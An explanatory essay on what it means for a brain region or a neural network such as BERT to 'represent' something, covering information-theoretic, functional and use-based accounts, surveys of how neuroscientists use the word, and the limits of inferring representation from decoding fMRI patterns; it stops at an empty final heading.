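# Thin and thick senses of "representation" in neuroscience and machine learning

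## What does it mean to say that a brain or a network represents something?

In neuroscience, psychology and machine learning, a representation is a state inside a system that stands for something else. A pattern of firing neurons may stand for a face, and a list of numbers inside a computer program may stand for a word's grammatical role. Scientists use such states to explain how brains and artificial neural networks (programs made of many simple connected units and trained on examples) turn inputs into outputs. Researchers agree much less on what a state has to do to count as a representation. Favela and Machery, in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023), surveyed 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers and found them unsure which kinds of brain activity qualify. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*,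 doubt that any single definition would satisfy even their own group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists.

Claims that a brain or a network represents something are common in both neuroscience and machine learning. A neuroscientist might write that the fusiform face area, a small region on the underside of the brain, represents faces. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a classic example. A machine learning researcher might write that one layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, represents part of speech, meaning whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on. What would make either claim true?

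Philosophers call the thing that does the representing the vehicle. In the brain it is a pattern of activity across neurons, and in BERT it is an activation vector, the list of numbers that a layer produces for each word. The content is what the vehicle is about, and so what it can be right or wrong about. With a street map of Toronto, the vehicle is paper and ink, and the content is that the streets are laid out in a certain way. Even complete knowledge of the vehicle does not settle what its content is. Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that researchers can trace every calculation a network performs on its activation vectors and still learn very little about how it handles something like part of speech.

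### Four conditions and three senses

Harding imagines a version of BERT trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. It wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher proposes that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation requires four things to be true.

1. There is an internal state. BERT produces an activation vector at the word "waltzes".
2. The state carries information about the feature. Across many sentences, the vectors at nouns differ in some regular way from the vectors at verbs.
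3. The system uses that information. BERT's later layers depend on the noun–verb difference when they compute the verdict.
4. The state can be wrong. The vector at "waltzes" can be of the sort that normally goes with verbs, although the word is a noun in this sentence.

Harding builds her account of representation on information, use and misrepresentation, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same criteria to neural networks. A state misrepresents when it stands for something that is not so. Much of the confusion around the word "represent" arises when people claim that one of these conditions holds and readers take them to mean all of them. It helps to distinguish three senses of the word.

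| Sense | What has to hold | What "this layer represents part of speech" then means |
|---|---|---|
| Activation sense | There is an internal state | The layer produces some vector for each word; mention of part of speech adds nothing |
| Thin sense | The state carries information about the feature | Part of speech correlates with the vector, or an observer could work it out from the vector |
| Thick sense | The state carries the information, the system uses it, and the state can be wrong | BERT relies on the vector for part of speech, and makes characteristic mistakes when the vector is off |

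In machine learning, "representation" usually has the activation sense, and Harding notes that it is often just a synonym for "intermediate activation". Much of neuroscience uses the thin sense, though readers often assume the thick one.

An internal state can have effects without the system using the information it carries. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of someone who mops up spilled milk with a map of Toronto. The map helps clean up the milk, but its information about streets plays no part. A person uses that information when their route through the city would change if the map showed something different. The same standard applies inside a brain. Baker and colleagues cite studies in which electrical stimulation of the fusiform face area produced face-like percepts, and others in which damage to it impaired face recognition while sparing other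 visual abilities. Changing an internal state directly in this way, to see what changes downstream, is called an intervention.

Baker and colleagues also describe a grade between carrying information and using it, in which the information bears on the system's goals and has a format that later stages could read. For instance, the retina's output already contains information about which object is in view, but in a tangled form that the brain has to process heavily. Later visual areas carry it in a form that a simple weighted sum can pick out. This difference helps to explain what the areas in between are for. But later stages may not use information in a readable format, so being usable isn't enough for representation in the thick sense.

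### How much information?

The phrase "carries information" has an exact meaning, which comes from the mathematical theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. Start with entropy, the uncertainty about a variable. If Z is the feature of interest and p(z) is the probability of each value it can take, then

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

in units of bits. The conditional entropy H(Z|R) is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, once one knows the internal state R. Mutual information is the difference between the two, or how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about Z:

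I(Z;R) = H(Z) − H(Z|R).

Pohl and colleagues illustrate their framework with a brain that responds to the ripeness of apples. For a simpler version, suppose a network sorts apples, half of them ripe. One internal unit is either on or off, and it agrees with ripeness on 90% of apples, with its errors split evenly between ripe and unripe ones. Out of 100 apples, the unit is on for 45 of the 50 ripe ones and 5 of the 50 unripe ones.

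Before anyone looks at the unit, ripe and unripe are equally likely, so H(Z) is exactly 1 bit. Now suppose the unit is on. That happens for 50 apples, of which 45 are ripe, so the odds have moved to 0.9 against 0.1. The remaining uncertainty is

−(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.469 bits.

When the unit is off the odds are the mirror image and the figure is the same, so H(Z|R) is 0.469 and I(Z;R) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. An observer who guesses from the unit will be right nine times in ten, yet the unit removes only a little over half of the uncertainty. (A unit that responded to colour could do equally well, if the red apples tended to be the ripe ones.)

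The calculation gives the same result in the other direction. The unit is on for 50 apples in 100, so H(R) is 1 bit. Given that an apple is ripe, the unit is on with probability 0.9, so H(R|Z) is 0.469 bits and the mutual information is again 0.531 bits. Mutual information is always symmetric, so ripeness carries as much information about the unit as the unit carries about ripeness. But nobody thinks that an apple's ripeness represents the state of a unit in a sorting machine. Representation runs one way, from the vehicle to what it is about, so a symmetric quantity cannot determine its direction.

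The amount of information also doesn't depend on whether the unit is mistaken. Suppose an engineer reverses the unit, so that it is now on for 5 of the ripe apples and 45 of the unripe ones. It agrees with ripeness on 10% of apples and still carries 0.531 bits. If the rest of the network still treats "on" as "ripe", it will discard most of the good fruit. Baker and colleagues make the same point with people who wear prism glasses that flip the image entering the eye. At first the wearers reach left for things on their right. Their visual states depend on the scene as closely as anyone else's do, so information alone gives no reason to say that their visual systems have the locations wrong.

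Researchers can rarely compute mutual information directly for thousands of neurons, so they usually train a statistical model to predict the feature from the recorded activity. This model is called a decoder in neuroscience and a probe when the activity comes from an artificial network. To test the claim about BERT, a researcher would run many sentences through the model, save the activation vector at each word, and label it with the correct part of speech. The researcher would then train the probe on some of these labeled vectors to output a probability for each part of speech, and test it on the rest.

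A common score is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the probe assigns low probability to the correct label. As Harding explains, the expected loss cannot fall below H(Z|R), so a low loss guarantees that R carries at least a certain amount of information about Z. For the apples, the best possible decoder assigns 90% to "ripe" when the unit is on and 10% when it is off. Its expected loss is 0.469 bits, which establishes the full 0.531 bits of information. A decoder that assigned 70% and 30% would have an expected loss of about 0.637 bits and establish only 0.363. Either result supports a claim of representation in the thin sense. But the researcher supplies the decoder, so its success does not show that anything in the brain or the network does the same job.

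### Signs, maps and functions

Philosophers have mostly held that representing something takes more than carrying information about it. In their standard examples, smoke carries information about fire, and tree rings carry information about the tree's growth. The philosopher Fred Dretske called this relation indication. As Stich (1990) explains in *Building Belief*, one state of affairs can indicate another only if the other has occurred, so an indicator cannot be mistaken. A looser definition, like that of mutual information, requires only that smoke make fire likely, and smoke will then sometimes appear without fire. But if a smoke machine fools a passer-by, the error is the passer-by's, because the smoke was never supposed to mean anything.

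A map, by contrast, can show a road that does not exist, and the map itself is then wrong. The possibility of error matters because it lets representations explain failure as well as success. A driver ends up in a field because the map showed a road there, and BERT rejects a grammatical sentence because one of its vectors marked a noun as a verb. Most philosophers who write on the subject therefore treat the capacity to misrepresent as essential. Yetman, however, accepts that representations can be inaccurate but does not include the capacity for error in his conditions, arguing that what a representation leads to also depends on how the system uses it.

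The most influential account of where a standard of correctness comes from when nobody intends it appeals to function. Something can have a function it fails to perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a pineal gland, which has the function of secreting melatonin even when it is damaged and cannot. Dretske applied this idea to indicators. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with temperature, as any such strip does, but it represents the temperature because its function in the device is to indicate it. A designer gives the strip that function, and in an animal, learning can give one to an internal state. Suppose a rat learns that pressing a bar yields food when a light is on. An internal state that correlates with the light comes to trigger the pressing because of that correlation, and so acquires the function of indicating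 the light. If the state later occurs in the dark, it misrepresents the light as being on.

Ruth Millikan looks instead at the part of the system that consumes the representation. Her 1984 book gave this approach its first full formulation, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation*. A frog flicks its tongue at small, dark, moving things. On her view, the visual state behind the flick means "frog food" because the flick fed the frog's ancestors, and so helped to preserve the mechanism, only when there was food in that spot. The philosopher Nicholas Shea has a more general account that covers deep neural networks as well as brains. On his account, internal states stand in exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation, and interact in internal processes, and all this serves a task or function that natural selection or learning has stabilised.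 On any of these theories, history or purpose has to single out what a state represents from the many things it correlates with. Whether function can single out just one is contested. Stich asks why the rat's state should be about the light rather than about the fact that pressing the bar will now produce food, and he finds no way to decide.

### Ramsey's complaint

The philosopher William Ramsey thinks the word "representation" has drifted toward a thin sense. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the first chapter of his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, he asks readers to imagine a theory that explains a mental ability without representations. It would presumably describe a mechanism whose internal states respond to particular inputs and help to produce the behaviour. But by current habits those states would count as representing the inputs, so the theory would count as representational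 too. In many places, Ramsey writes, the term now means little more than an "inner" or "causally relevant" state. He compares the notion of representation to the celestial spheres, which astronomers kept for some time after Copernicus had removed the main reason for believing in them.

Ramsey (2015), in *Must Cognition Be Representational?*, argues that this loose usage arises partly because, if a theory has to posit representations to count as cognitive science, people will stretch the word until their own theory qualifies. Yetman extends the complaint to machine learning, where practitioners apply the term to nearly anything between a network's input and its output. The complaint is clearly correct for the activation sense, in which every working network has representations by definition and no experiment could show otherwise. The harm depends on how the word is used. Baker and colleagues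 defend the loose usage because it lets computer scientists compare the mathematical properties of different internal states without first settling a philosophical dispute. Someone who calls a layer's output a representation and measures its geometry has claimed nothing that Ramsey would need to deny. His objection applies when the word is used to explain why the system behaves as it does.

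## What do neuroscientists mean by "representation"?

Ramsey's complaint is about how scientists use the word "representation", and two surveys have checked it against what scientists say. The earlier one asked neuroscientists to define the word. The later one, by Favela and Machery, showed researchers a brain recording and asked whether the word applied. Both suggest that neuroscientists use the word less carelessly than Ramsey fears, but less strictly than most philosophers would like.

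### Asking for a definition

For *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, Vilarroya (2017) sought researchers who already used the word in their work. He searched a database for papers from 2010 to 2015 in two fields that had "represent" in the title, abstract or keywords. One field studies place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. The other uses multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA), in which researchers train a decoder to tell from a brain scan what a person was seeing or doing. He excluded papers in which the word just meant "portray", as in a figure that represents the position of a cell, and removed duplicate authors. That left 266 people, 134 from place-cell research and 132 from MVPA.

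In the spring of 2016 he emailed them four questions. He asked for their intuitive definition of representation, whether it can be measured, what the measure would be, and at what scale to look for it (a cell, a local population, a network). He stressed "intuitive" because he did not want dictionary definitions. He got replies from 102 people (38%), while 14 declined, mostly for lack of time, and 150 never answered.

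All but one of the respondents agreed on a bare frame, in which there is something in the brain, there is something in the environment, and the former stands for the latter. Beyond that Vilarroya found about as many definitions as replies. He sorted them by their verbs into four families:

- Some wrote that neural activity "points to" or "designates" a thing, which leaves open how it manages to do so.
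- Some wrote that it carries information about the thing. Vilarroya notes that two ideas of information are in play here. Place-cell researchers usually mean Shannon's statistical quantity, while MVPA researchers usually mean the thing that the signal is about, such as a rabbit or a banana.
- Some wrote that it "encodes" the thing, which suggests a formal correspondence between features of the activity, such as the rate and timing of spikes, and features of the world.
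- Some wrote that it "maps", "models" or "mirrors" the thing, as a street map shares the layout of a city. The difficulty, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised, is that a patient enough person can find some such mapping between almost any two patterns.

Vilarroya warns against inferring a theory from anyone's choice of verb, and the four families are compatible with one another. He also does not say how many replies fall into each, so his survey cannot establish that the thin sense is the majority view. He thinks most respondents would accept a minimal definition, in which a neural representation is a pattern of activity that "stands for some environmental feature" in the brain's internal workings. Supporters of the thin and thick senses could both accept this definition, because their disagreement is about what it takes to stand for something.

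Some of the replies went beyond correlation. One respondent said that a representation should let a subject "re-experience the original stimulus" when it is no longer there. Another warned that some so-called representations will be "merely epiphenomenal, indicating something to the experimenter" and having nothing to do with the operation of the brain. Vilarroya draws a list of criteria from such remarks and the published literature. The pattern must be able to function when the thing it represents is absent, as planning and remembering require. The thing must also matter to the animal. He imagines a scientist who finds neurons that respond to all and only objects lighter than 125 grams. Unless that weight affects how the animal behaves, even a perfect correlation is probably a coincidence. Finally, the organism must be able to get things wrong, for instance by taking a fox for a rabbit.

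Respondents set a much lower standard for measurement. They accepted almost any statistic that links activity to a feature, and the only condition Vilarroya could identify was that the link be reliable, so that it holds on other occasions and under other methods. His question had offered "mutual information, reliable correlations" as examples of a measure, so it is not surprising that people named them, but he also found that statistical correlation underlies nearly every use of "representation" in the literature. He does describe a stricter test, in which a researcher activates the pattern in the absence of its normal cause and sees whether it contributes to the animal's inferences as it normally would. He considers this an indirect check that existing methods allow, but those methods may not be able to prove independently that the pattern works as a substitute for the thing itself. For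 MVPA, he leaves the proof of a contribution to inference to future work, but he finds some encouragement in studies of imagined movements, where the patterns overlap with those for actual movements.

So the definitions these neuroscientists gave are often thicker than anything they measure. The survey gives less evidence about whether they have the definition or the measurement in mind when they write that some neurons represent a location.

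### Asking whether the word fits

People often use a word in ways their own definition of it would not predict. Favela and Machery's *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* therefore uses elicitation instead of asking for definitions. In this method from linguistics, researchers present a case, ask whether a word fits, and infer from the answers what people take the word to mean.

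Each participant read four short accounts of experiments, in random order. In a typical one, people look at alternating pictures of faces and houses while researchers record from the fusiform face area, and a graph shows the activity rising and falling. The participant then rated six descriptions of that activity from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). Two were causal (the activity *responds to* or *processes* the stimulus). Three were what philosophers call intentional, meaning that they treat the activity as standing for something (it *represents*, *is about* or *identifies* the stimulus). The sixth was that the activity *carries information about* the stimulus.

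To recruit participants, the team sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and advertised on blogs, mailing lists and social media. They received 736 completed surveys, about one for every twenty emails, from a self-selected group. They then excluded anyone who lacked at least graduate-student standing, could not say at the end what the study had been about, or gave the same number for every answer. They also dropped the 52 self-described cognitive scientists as too few to analyse, which departed from their preregistered plan. The degrees of freedom in the published statistics imply that about 520 people remained, roughly 177 of them neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and the rest philosophers.

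In the first three studies, different participants saw different versions of the experiment. Favela and Machery counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.005, and called anything between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive". The effect size η² is the share of the total variation in ratings that a factor accounts for.

| Study | What differed between the versions | Effect on the six ratings together | Effect on "represents" |
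|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scale | The recording came from one neuron, or from the whole area | η² ≤ 0.001, p = 0.06 | None detected |
| 2. Specificity | The area responded only to faces, or to houses as well | η² = 0.03, p < 0.001 | Clear for psychologists, uncertain for neuroscientists |
| 3. Function | The area merely correlated with the stimulus, or also belonged to a larger network | η² = 0.002, p = 0.009 | None detected |

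None of these changes mattered nearly as much as the choice of verb, which accounted for between 19% and 23% of the variation in each study. Participants accepted "responds to", "processes" and "carries information about", but the average neuroscientist or psychologist neither agreed nor disagreed with "represents", "identifies" and "is about". Most individual ratings also lay near the middle, so the average does not hide a split between two camps. Ratings hardly differed between disciplines. Yet when asked directly whether cognition involves representations, an overwhelming majority in all three disciplines said yes.

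Neuroscientists distinguished causal from intentional words less clearly than this summary suggests. In Study 1 they rated "is about" and "processes" similarly, and the difference between their ratings of "represents" and "processes" was only suggestive.

The effect sizes published for Study 2 seem to be wrong. Favela and Machery compared ratings of "represents" between people who read that the area responded only to faces and people who read that it also responded to houses. They report a Cohen's d (the difference between two group averages, in standard deviations) of 0.1 for neuroscientists and 0.3 for psychologists. But for two groups of n people each, d is about t × √(2/n), where t is the test statistic. For the psychologists, t was 5.7 (ignoring its sign) with about 80 people in each group, which gives a d of 0.9. For the neuroscientists, t was 1.9 with about 88 in each group, which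 gives a d of nearly 0.3. On these figures, specificity had a large effect on psychologists' ratings. It may well have affected neuroscientists' ratings too, but the sample was too small to settle it (p = 0.059).

The same caution applies to Study 3, which is the most relevant to the thick sense because it comes closest to testing the role of use. Telling participants that the face area was part of a larger network shifted the six ratings slightly overall and had no detectable effect on "represents". Even that small shift may be overstated, because the statistics appear to treat each person's six ratings as independent observations, which makes differences between groups look more certain than they are. But with two groups of 88 neuroscientists, the study had a four-in-five chance of reaching even the suggestive threshold only if the true difference was at least about 0.4 standard deviations,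 so it could easily have missed a smaller effect of function.

Study 4 had a single version, in which an area that responds to faces responds once to a house. On average, neuroscientists and psychologists disagreed that the brain had misrepresented the house (p < 0.001 against the midpoint), contrary to Favela and Machery's prediction. Philosophers were less reluctant to say that it had.

### Does hesitation show confusion?

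Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is unclear and confused, using both words in a semi-technical way. Machery explained the terms in Middlebrooks (2025), *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?*, which brought the two together with three of their critics. A concept is unclear if people who use it have few commitments about what follows from applying it. It is confused if they use one word for two different things, in this case representations, such as maps, which can be wrong, and natural signs, such as smoke, which cannot.

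The charge of unclarity rests on the ratings at the midpoint. Richmond (2023), in *Commentary: Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, accepts that these ratings show scientists can't confidently sort brain activity into representations and everything else, but denies that much follows from them. Scientists can use a concept for more than sorting. Researchers who study misinformation as if it were a virus don't believe it is one, but they want to use epidemiologists' models. Engineers likewise use fluid mechanics to model traffic, and a survey asking whether they agreed that "the traffic is a fluid" wouldn't capture why they do so. Richmond would rather study what scientists can do once they have described something as a representation. Psychologists have done this with the concept of function, by testing which predictions people can make from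 a functional description and which from a mechanistic one.

Richmond's comparison has a weak spot. Engineers do not seriously claim in their papers that traffic is a fluid, whereas neuroscientists do write that the face area represents faces, and many readers assume they mean it. His argument works best if the neuroscientists are speaking loosely too. Favela and Machery concede something close to this in *Reply to Ben Baker*, where they agree that we should not take neuroscientists literally when they ascribe content to brain states. If so, a neutral rating may record how people respond when asked to take a convenient expression at face value.

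The participants' hesitation over these stories does not suggest that they had the thin sense in mind, and if anything it counts against treating "represents" and "carries information about" as synonyms. The stories supplied everything the thin sense requires. In one version of Study 2, for example, the area responded only to faces. If neuroscientists used "represents" to mean "carries information about", they should have rated the two descriptions alike, and they did not.

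The philosopher Frances Egan disagrees. She told Middlebrooks that neuroscientists have a purely informational or causal notion in mind and are not confused about it. On her account, they choose the weightier word "represents" because it connects the mechanism they have found to the ability they set out to explain, such as grasping a coffee cup without knocking it over. The word also picks out one important part of a complicated causal process. When a frog snaps at a fly, a great deal happens in its eye and brain, and saying that one state represents a fly directs attention to the part that explains the catch. Machery replied, citing the data, that scientists readily say the brain responds to a stimulus but are ambivalent about saying it represents one, so they can't mean the same thing by both verbs.

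The neuroscientist John Krakauer thought that the survey had created the distinction it measured. He said that in everyday work his colleagues switch between the two ideas and notice only when somebody puts them side by side. That would explain the oddest feature of the results, their poor match with what scientists publish. Favela and Machery quote an article on finger movement in which the cortex "represents" things and something else is "well-represented in neural state space". They asked, "Why were participants so shy in our study?" in *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"*, in answer to a reader's comment. The format probably contributed, because a participant who sees "represents" next to "responds to" can easily choose the safer claim, whereas someone writing a paper has no list of alternatives to compare. Richmond adds in a footnote that the people asking were philosophers,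 who have a reputation for being particular about this word. If Krakauer and Richmond are right, the ratings show which claims scientists will endorse on reflection, and are a poor guide to what they mean when they write.

The charge of confusion, the weaker of the two, rests mostly on Study 4. Participants had to rate all six descriptions as possible errors, and the choice of verb accounted for only 2% of the variation, a tenth of its share in the other studies. People were reluctant to say the brain had made an error, whichever verb was used, so their reluctance reveals little about "represents" in particular. A commenter on the précis suggested that a scientist might want to know much more about what a brain area is doing before saying that it has done it wrong. Favela and Machery granted that their data could not exclude this, and countered only that the face area is so well known for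 processing faces that a response to a house does look like a failure. Machery also pointed out to Middlebrooks that researchers in one influential tradition in neuroscience assess accuracy all the time. They model perception as statistical inference and use the idea to explain visual illusions, so they can hardly think that brain states are never wrong.

The function study also has problems. In *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, the philosopher Ben Baker observes that it varied only causal function, meaning what a part contributes to the system around it. It did not vary function in the sense of what a part is for, which many philosophers would say matters more. He proposes two further versions of the study. In one, the activity plays a part in a small process found in a single species, and in the other, it serves a large process that evolved long ago. If scientists care about what helps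 an animal survive and reproduce, the second should draw more agreement. Favela and Machery doubted that mentioning evolution would have changed anything, but agreed that only an experiment could tell.

A more basic problem is that the participants were experts. Nearly every neuroscientist knows that the fusiform face area contributes to face recognition, so the people in the "mere correlation" group already had much of the information that the other group received. Belonging to a network also doesn't show that the network uses the information the area carries. No participant read that stimulating the area had changed what someone saw, or that damage to it had made faces unrecognisable, and such evidence might have changed the ratings. All four stories also concerned the same patch of cortex, so the results may not extend to place cells or to neurons that track a decision.

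Some of the vagueness may come from grouping different kinds of neuroscientists together. The survey pooled molecular, cognitive and systems neuroscientists because there were too few of each to analyse separately. Rosa Cao, who trained in neuroscience before turning to philosophy, told Middlebrooks that usage depends on people's backgrounds. In systems neuroscience, she said, "representation" often means the current pattern of neural activity and its shape, which is the activation sense. Researchers with a background in computer science apply it to anything that carries information about the stimulus, whether or not anything downstream uses that information. Middlebrooks, a neuroscientist himself, recognised this first usage in his own surroundings. Krakauer was less willing to accept it as harmless shorthand, and quoted a paper on the geometry of neural activity in which neurons "represent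 the formation of decisions".

### Correlation, causal role and purpose

*Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2022) examines the role the word plays in neuroscience and the role it should play, rather than surveying what neuroscientists say it means. Konrad Kording, the senior author and a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perkins in *Defining Neural “Representation”* that the term "might mean something very different from one professor to another". The paper separates three aspects of a representation: it correlates with what it represents, it causally affects what the animal does, and it serves a purpose, which determines what counts as getting things right.

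The preprint *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2021) gives an example that shows why one might want to consider correlation, causal role and purpose together. Many animals try to escape when a dark shape grows quickly in their field of view. Suppose a researcher finds neural activity that rises whenever this happens. The activity correlates with a looming shape, and if it also reliably leads to escape, it has a causal role in behaviour. But escaping is worthwhile only because the shape may be something dangerous. To say that the activity represents danger, and that it misfires when the cause is a harmless shadow, one has to consider what the escape is for. The correlation could not supply this, and might even mislead. Missing a predator is far worse for an animal than fleeing from a shadow, so a good alarm will often go off when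 there is no danger.

The three aspects match the thick sense fairly well. Correlation corresponds to carrying information, and purpose gives the state a standard that it can fail to meet. Causal role is close to use but not quite the same, since a map used to mop up milk has a causal role but isn't used as a map. The preprint partly closes this gap by requiring evidence that the correspondence itself plays a causal part. It also has a fourth criterion, that the animal should be unable to produce the behaviour without the representation. Taken strictly, this is very demanding, because an animal with two independent ways of detecting a predator would not count as representing it in either of them. The published paper keeps only the first three criteria.

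Neuroscientists seldom present evidence for all three at once, and the preprint's account of how they study representation helps to explain why. One approach is to infer representations from behaviour. If an animal keeps track of a predator it can no longer see, it presumably represents the predator somehow, but its behaviour does not reveal where in the brain or in what form. Another is to vary a stimulus, record which neurons' activity varies with it, and plot how strongly they respond to each value. Baker, Lansdell and Kording call this correspondence between stimulus and activity the dominant paradigm. It is little evidence of whether the activity contributes to anything the animal does, and they think it cannot be enough to establish representation, because neural activity is bound to correspond to many things it does not represent.

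A third approach starts from a theory of what the brain is computing. When monkeys watch an ambiguous moving display, neurons in a region of the parietal cortex fire faster and faster. According to one theory, their firing rate represents the evidence so far that the motion is in one direction. On this theory, the neurons represent a quantity in a calculation rather than an object in the world, so the claim depends on whether the brain actually performs that calculation.

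Even so, neuroscientists seem to rely tacitly on more than correlation when they use the word. Pressing on a closed eye makes most people see spots of light, because cells in the retina respond to mechanical pressure as well as to light. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa point out in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation* that scientists say these cells represent light, but don't say that they represent pressure. In the thin sense, the cells should represent both. The difference is that their response to light is part of seeing, which is the ability the scientists want to explain. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa consider the word's remaining ambiguity normal for a science that does not yet know what its explanations will look like.

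Krakauer told Middlebrooks that Charles Sherrington, who worked out the stretch reflex, had little use for the word "representing", and that people do not usually say the sensors in a muscle represent its position and speed. When researchers find the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex, during a task that involves thinking, they readily say "represents", although the evidence is no better. Krakauer's explanation is that researchers have come to talk about neurons the way people talk about thoughts. Machery found it plausible that usage varies in this way across the nervous system, and said that researchers could easily check by analysing the text of published papers.

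## If something can be decoded from brain activity, does the brain represent it?

Much of the evidence for claims about what the brain represents comes from multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA), often of brain scans. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Blood oxygen changes when nearby neurons become more active. fMRI measurements are coarse, since a typical voxel in the primary visual cortex (V1), where the cortex first receives signals from the eyes, contains about 40,000 neurons (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016, *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*).

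### From a scan to a score

*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) explains decoding with an imaginary experiment. Volunteers lie in a scanner and look at striped patches, called gratings, that tilt one way on some trials and another way on the rest. The researcher wants to know whether activity in V1 differs between the two tilts.

The researcher measures the activity on every trial, which gives one number per voxel, and chooses a region to analyse, in this case part of V1. If the region contains N voxels, each trial is a point in a space with N dimensions. The researcher then trains a linear classifier, which multiplies each voxel's reading x by a weight w, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold c. It assigns a trial to one tilt if

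w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N > c

and to the other tilt if not. Training consists of finding the weights and the threshold that best sort one portion of the trials, for which the computer has the correct labels. The researcher then applies the finished rule to the trials left out of training. This matters because a region can have more voxels than there are trials, and some set of weights will then sort the training trials perfectly even if the readings are pure noise. Each portion of the data takes a turn as the test set, and the researcher averages the scores. Guessing would be right half the time, so accuracy reliably above 50% shows that the patterns for the two tilts differ.

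The method can find differences that older analyses missed. Suppose voxel A reads 102 on average for one tilt and 98 for the other, and voxel B does the reverse. The average over both voxels is 100 either way, so comparing regional averages shows no difference, but subtracting B from A separates the tilts. In an early study, Haxby and colleagues (2001) left the fusiform face area out of their analysis and found that patterns in the rest of the underside of the brain still distinguished faces from other objects.

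### The decoder's dictum

Researchers often also infer that if information can be decoded from a pattern of activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. Ritchie and colleagues named this inference the "decoder's dictum". They anticipate the objection that no careful scientist reasons this way, and answer it with examples from people who helped to develop the method. Kriegeskorte and Bandettini defined decoding in 2007 as "the reading out of representational content from measured activity". Hung and colleagues, who decoded the identity of objects from neurons in monkeys in 2005, wrote that their approach could characterise the information "represented in a cortical area". Woolgar and colleagues (2011) used decoding to find out the representational content of the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions active in many tasks. The habit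 continues in *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network* (2026), which describes its decoding of the same network as an evaluation of the "coding" of information.

Other studies use decoding without relying on the dictum. Harrison and Tong (2009) found that they could decode a grating from V1 while people held it in memory, and took this as a sign that the brain recruits V1 to preserve the image. Their claim concerns where processing happens and does not depend on a view of what V1 activity is about.

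In the thin sense of "represent", the dictum is almost trivially true. Ritchie and colleagues use a thicker sense, in which a representation carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. This matches the thick sense except that it doesn't require the capacity for error. In their sense, the dictum means that decodability is strong evidence that the system uses the information, and they reject that claim.

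One argument for the dictum is that the brain has to read its own signals, so any information it represents must be readable somehow. A neuron weights the signals it receives from other neurons by the strength of each connection, and fires if the total is high enough. A linear classifier does roughly the same. If a linear classifier can recover the tilt of a grating from V1, then a single neuron that received the same pattern could do so too. Information that a single neuron could read looks as though the brain has prepared it for use.

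### What is the classifier picking up?

Ritchie and colleagues reply that researchers seldom know what information a classifier has relied on. Their main example is decoding the orientation of gratings from V1. This ought to be an easy case, because V1 neurons respond to particular orientations and those with similar preferences sit together in columns. Kamitani and Tong (2005) showed that a classifier could read orientation from fMRI patterns in V1. But the columns in humans occur on a scale of about two millimetres, and a typical voxel is larger than that in every dimension, so each voxel should contain a mixture of preferences and respond about equally to every orientation.

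Researchers have proposed several explanations. Voxels may happen to contain slightly more neurons tuned to one tilt than to another, and the classifier may add up these small biases. Alternatively, V1 may have a large-scale bias, with each part responding more to lines that point from its place in the visual field towards the centre of gaze. The classifier may instead detect the response to the edges of the patch, which varies with the tilt of the stripes inside it. The classifier draws on the columns, the feature of V1 that the researchers set out to detect, only if the first explanation is right.

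Some evidence favours that account. *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*, published in 2013, reports that decoding also worked for stimuli that combined many orientations and did not differ strongly in overall form, which suggests that the voxel patterns reflect local responses to orientation. If this is right, the dictum gave the correct answer for V1. But this evidence took eight years and specially designed stimuli to obtain, even though researchers understand V1 better than any other area of the human brain. Four years later, Ritchie and colleagues still considered the matter open. Successful decoding is much weaker evidence of representation in a region whose code nobody knows.

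Classifiers can also pick up differences unrelated to the question being studied. In a study reported by Discover magazine, Todd and colleagues scanned people doing two tasks that were equally difficult on average. Some people found one task harder and some the other. Such differences cancel out in a group average but not in MVPA, which researchers usually run on each person separately. Several areas seemed to distinguish the tasks, but the effect disappeared when Todd and colleagues controlled for each person's reaction times, a rough measure of difficulty.

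Even when the information is the intended information, the brain may organise it differently. Some researchers describe each stimulus as a set of features, fit a model that predicts brain activity from those features, and then use the model to identify new stimuli. Success at this does not show that the brain encodes those features. For example, suppose the 17 binary digits of each number from 0 to 99,999 stand in for voxels, and the number's five decimal digits are the features given to the model. A linear regression fitted to nine-tenths of the numbers can then predict binary patterns for the rest. On average, its prediction is closer to the right pattern than to about 70% of the alternatives, compared with 50% by chance.

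The decimal model succeeds because decimal and binary notation are systematically related. The first binary digit is 1 for every number from 65,536 up, so guessing 1 when the first decimal digit is 7 or more, and 0 otherwise, is right for about 95% of numbers. The last binary digit, which is 1 for odd numbers, is much harder to predict, since no threshold on the last decimal digit is right for more than six numbers in ten. Binary notation doesn't use tens or hundreds, yet an experimenter who tried only the decimal model would see a clear success. A model built on the binary digits would predict the patterns perfectly, so comparing rival models helps, but it can only rank the models that somebody has thought of.

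### Could a neuron do the same?

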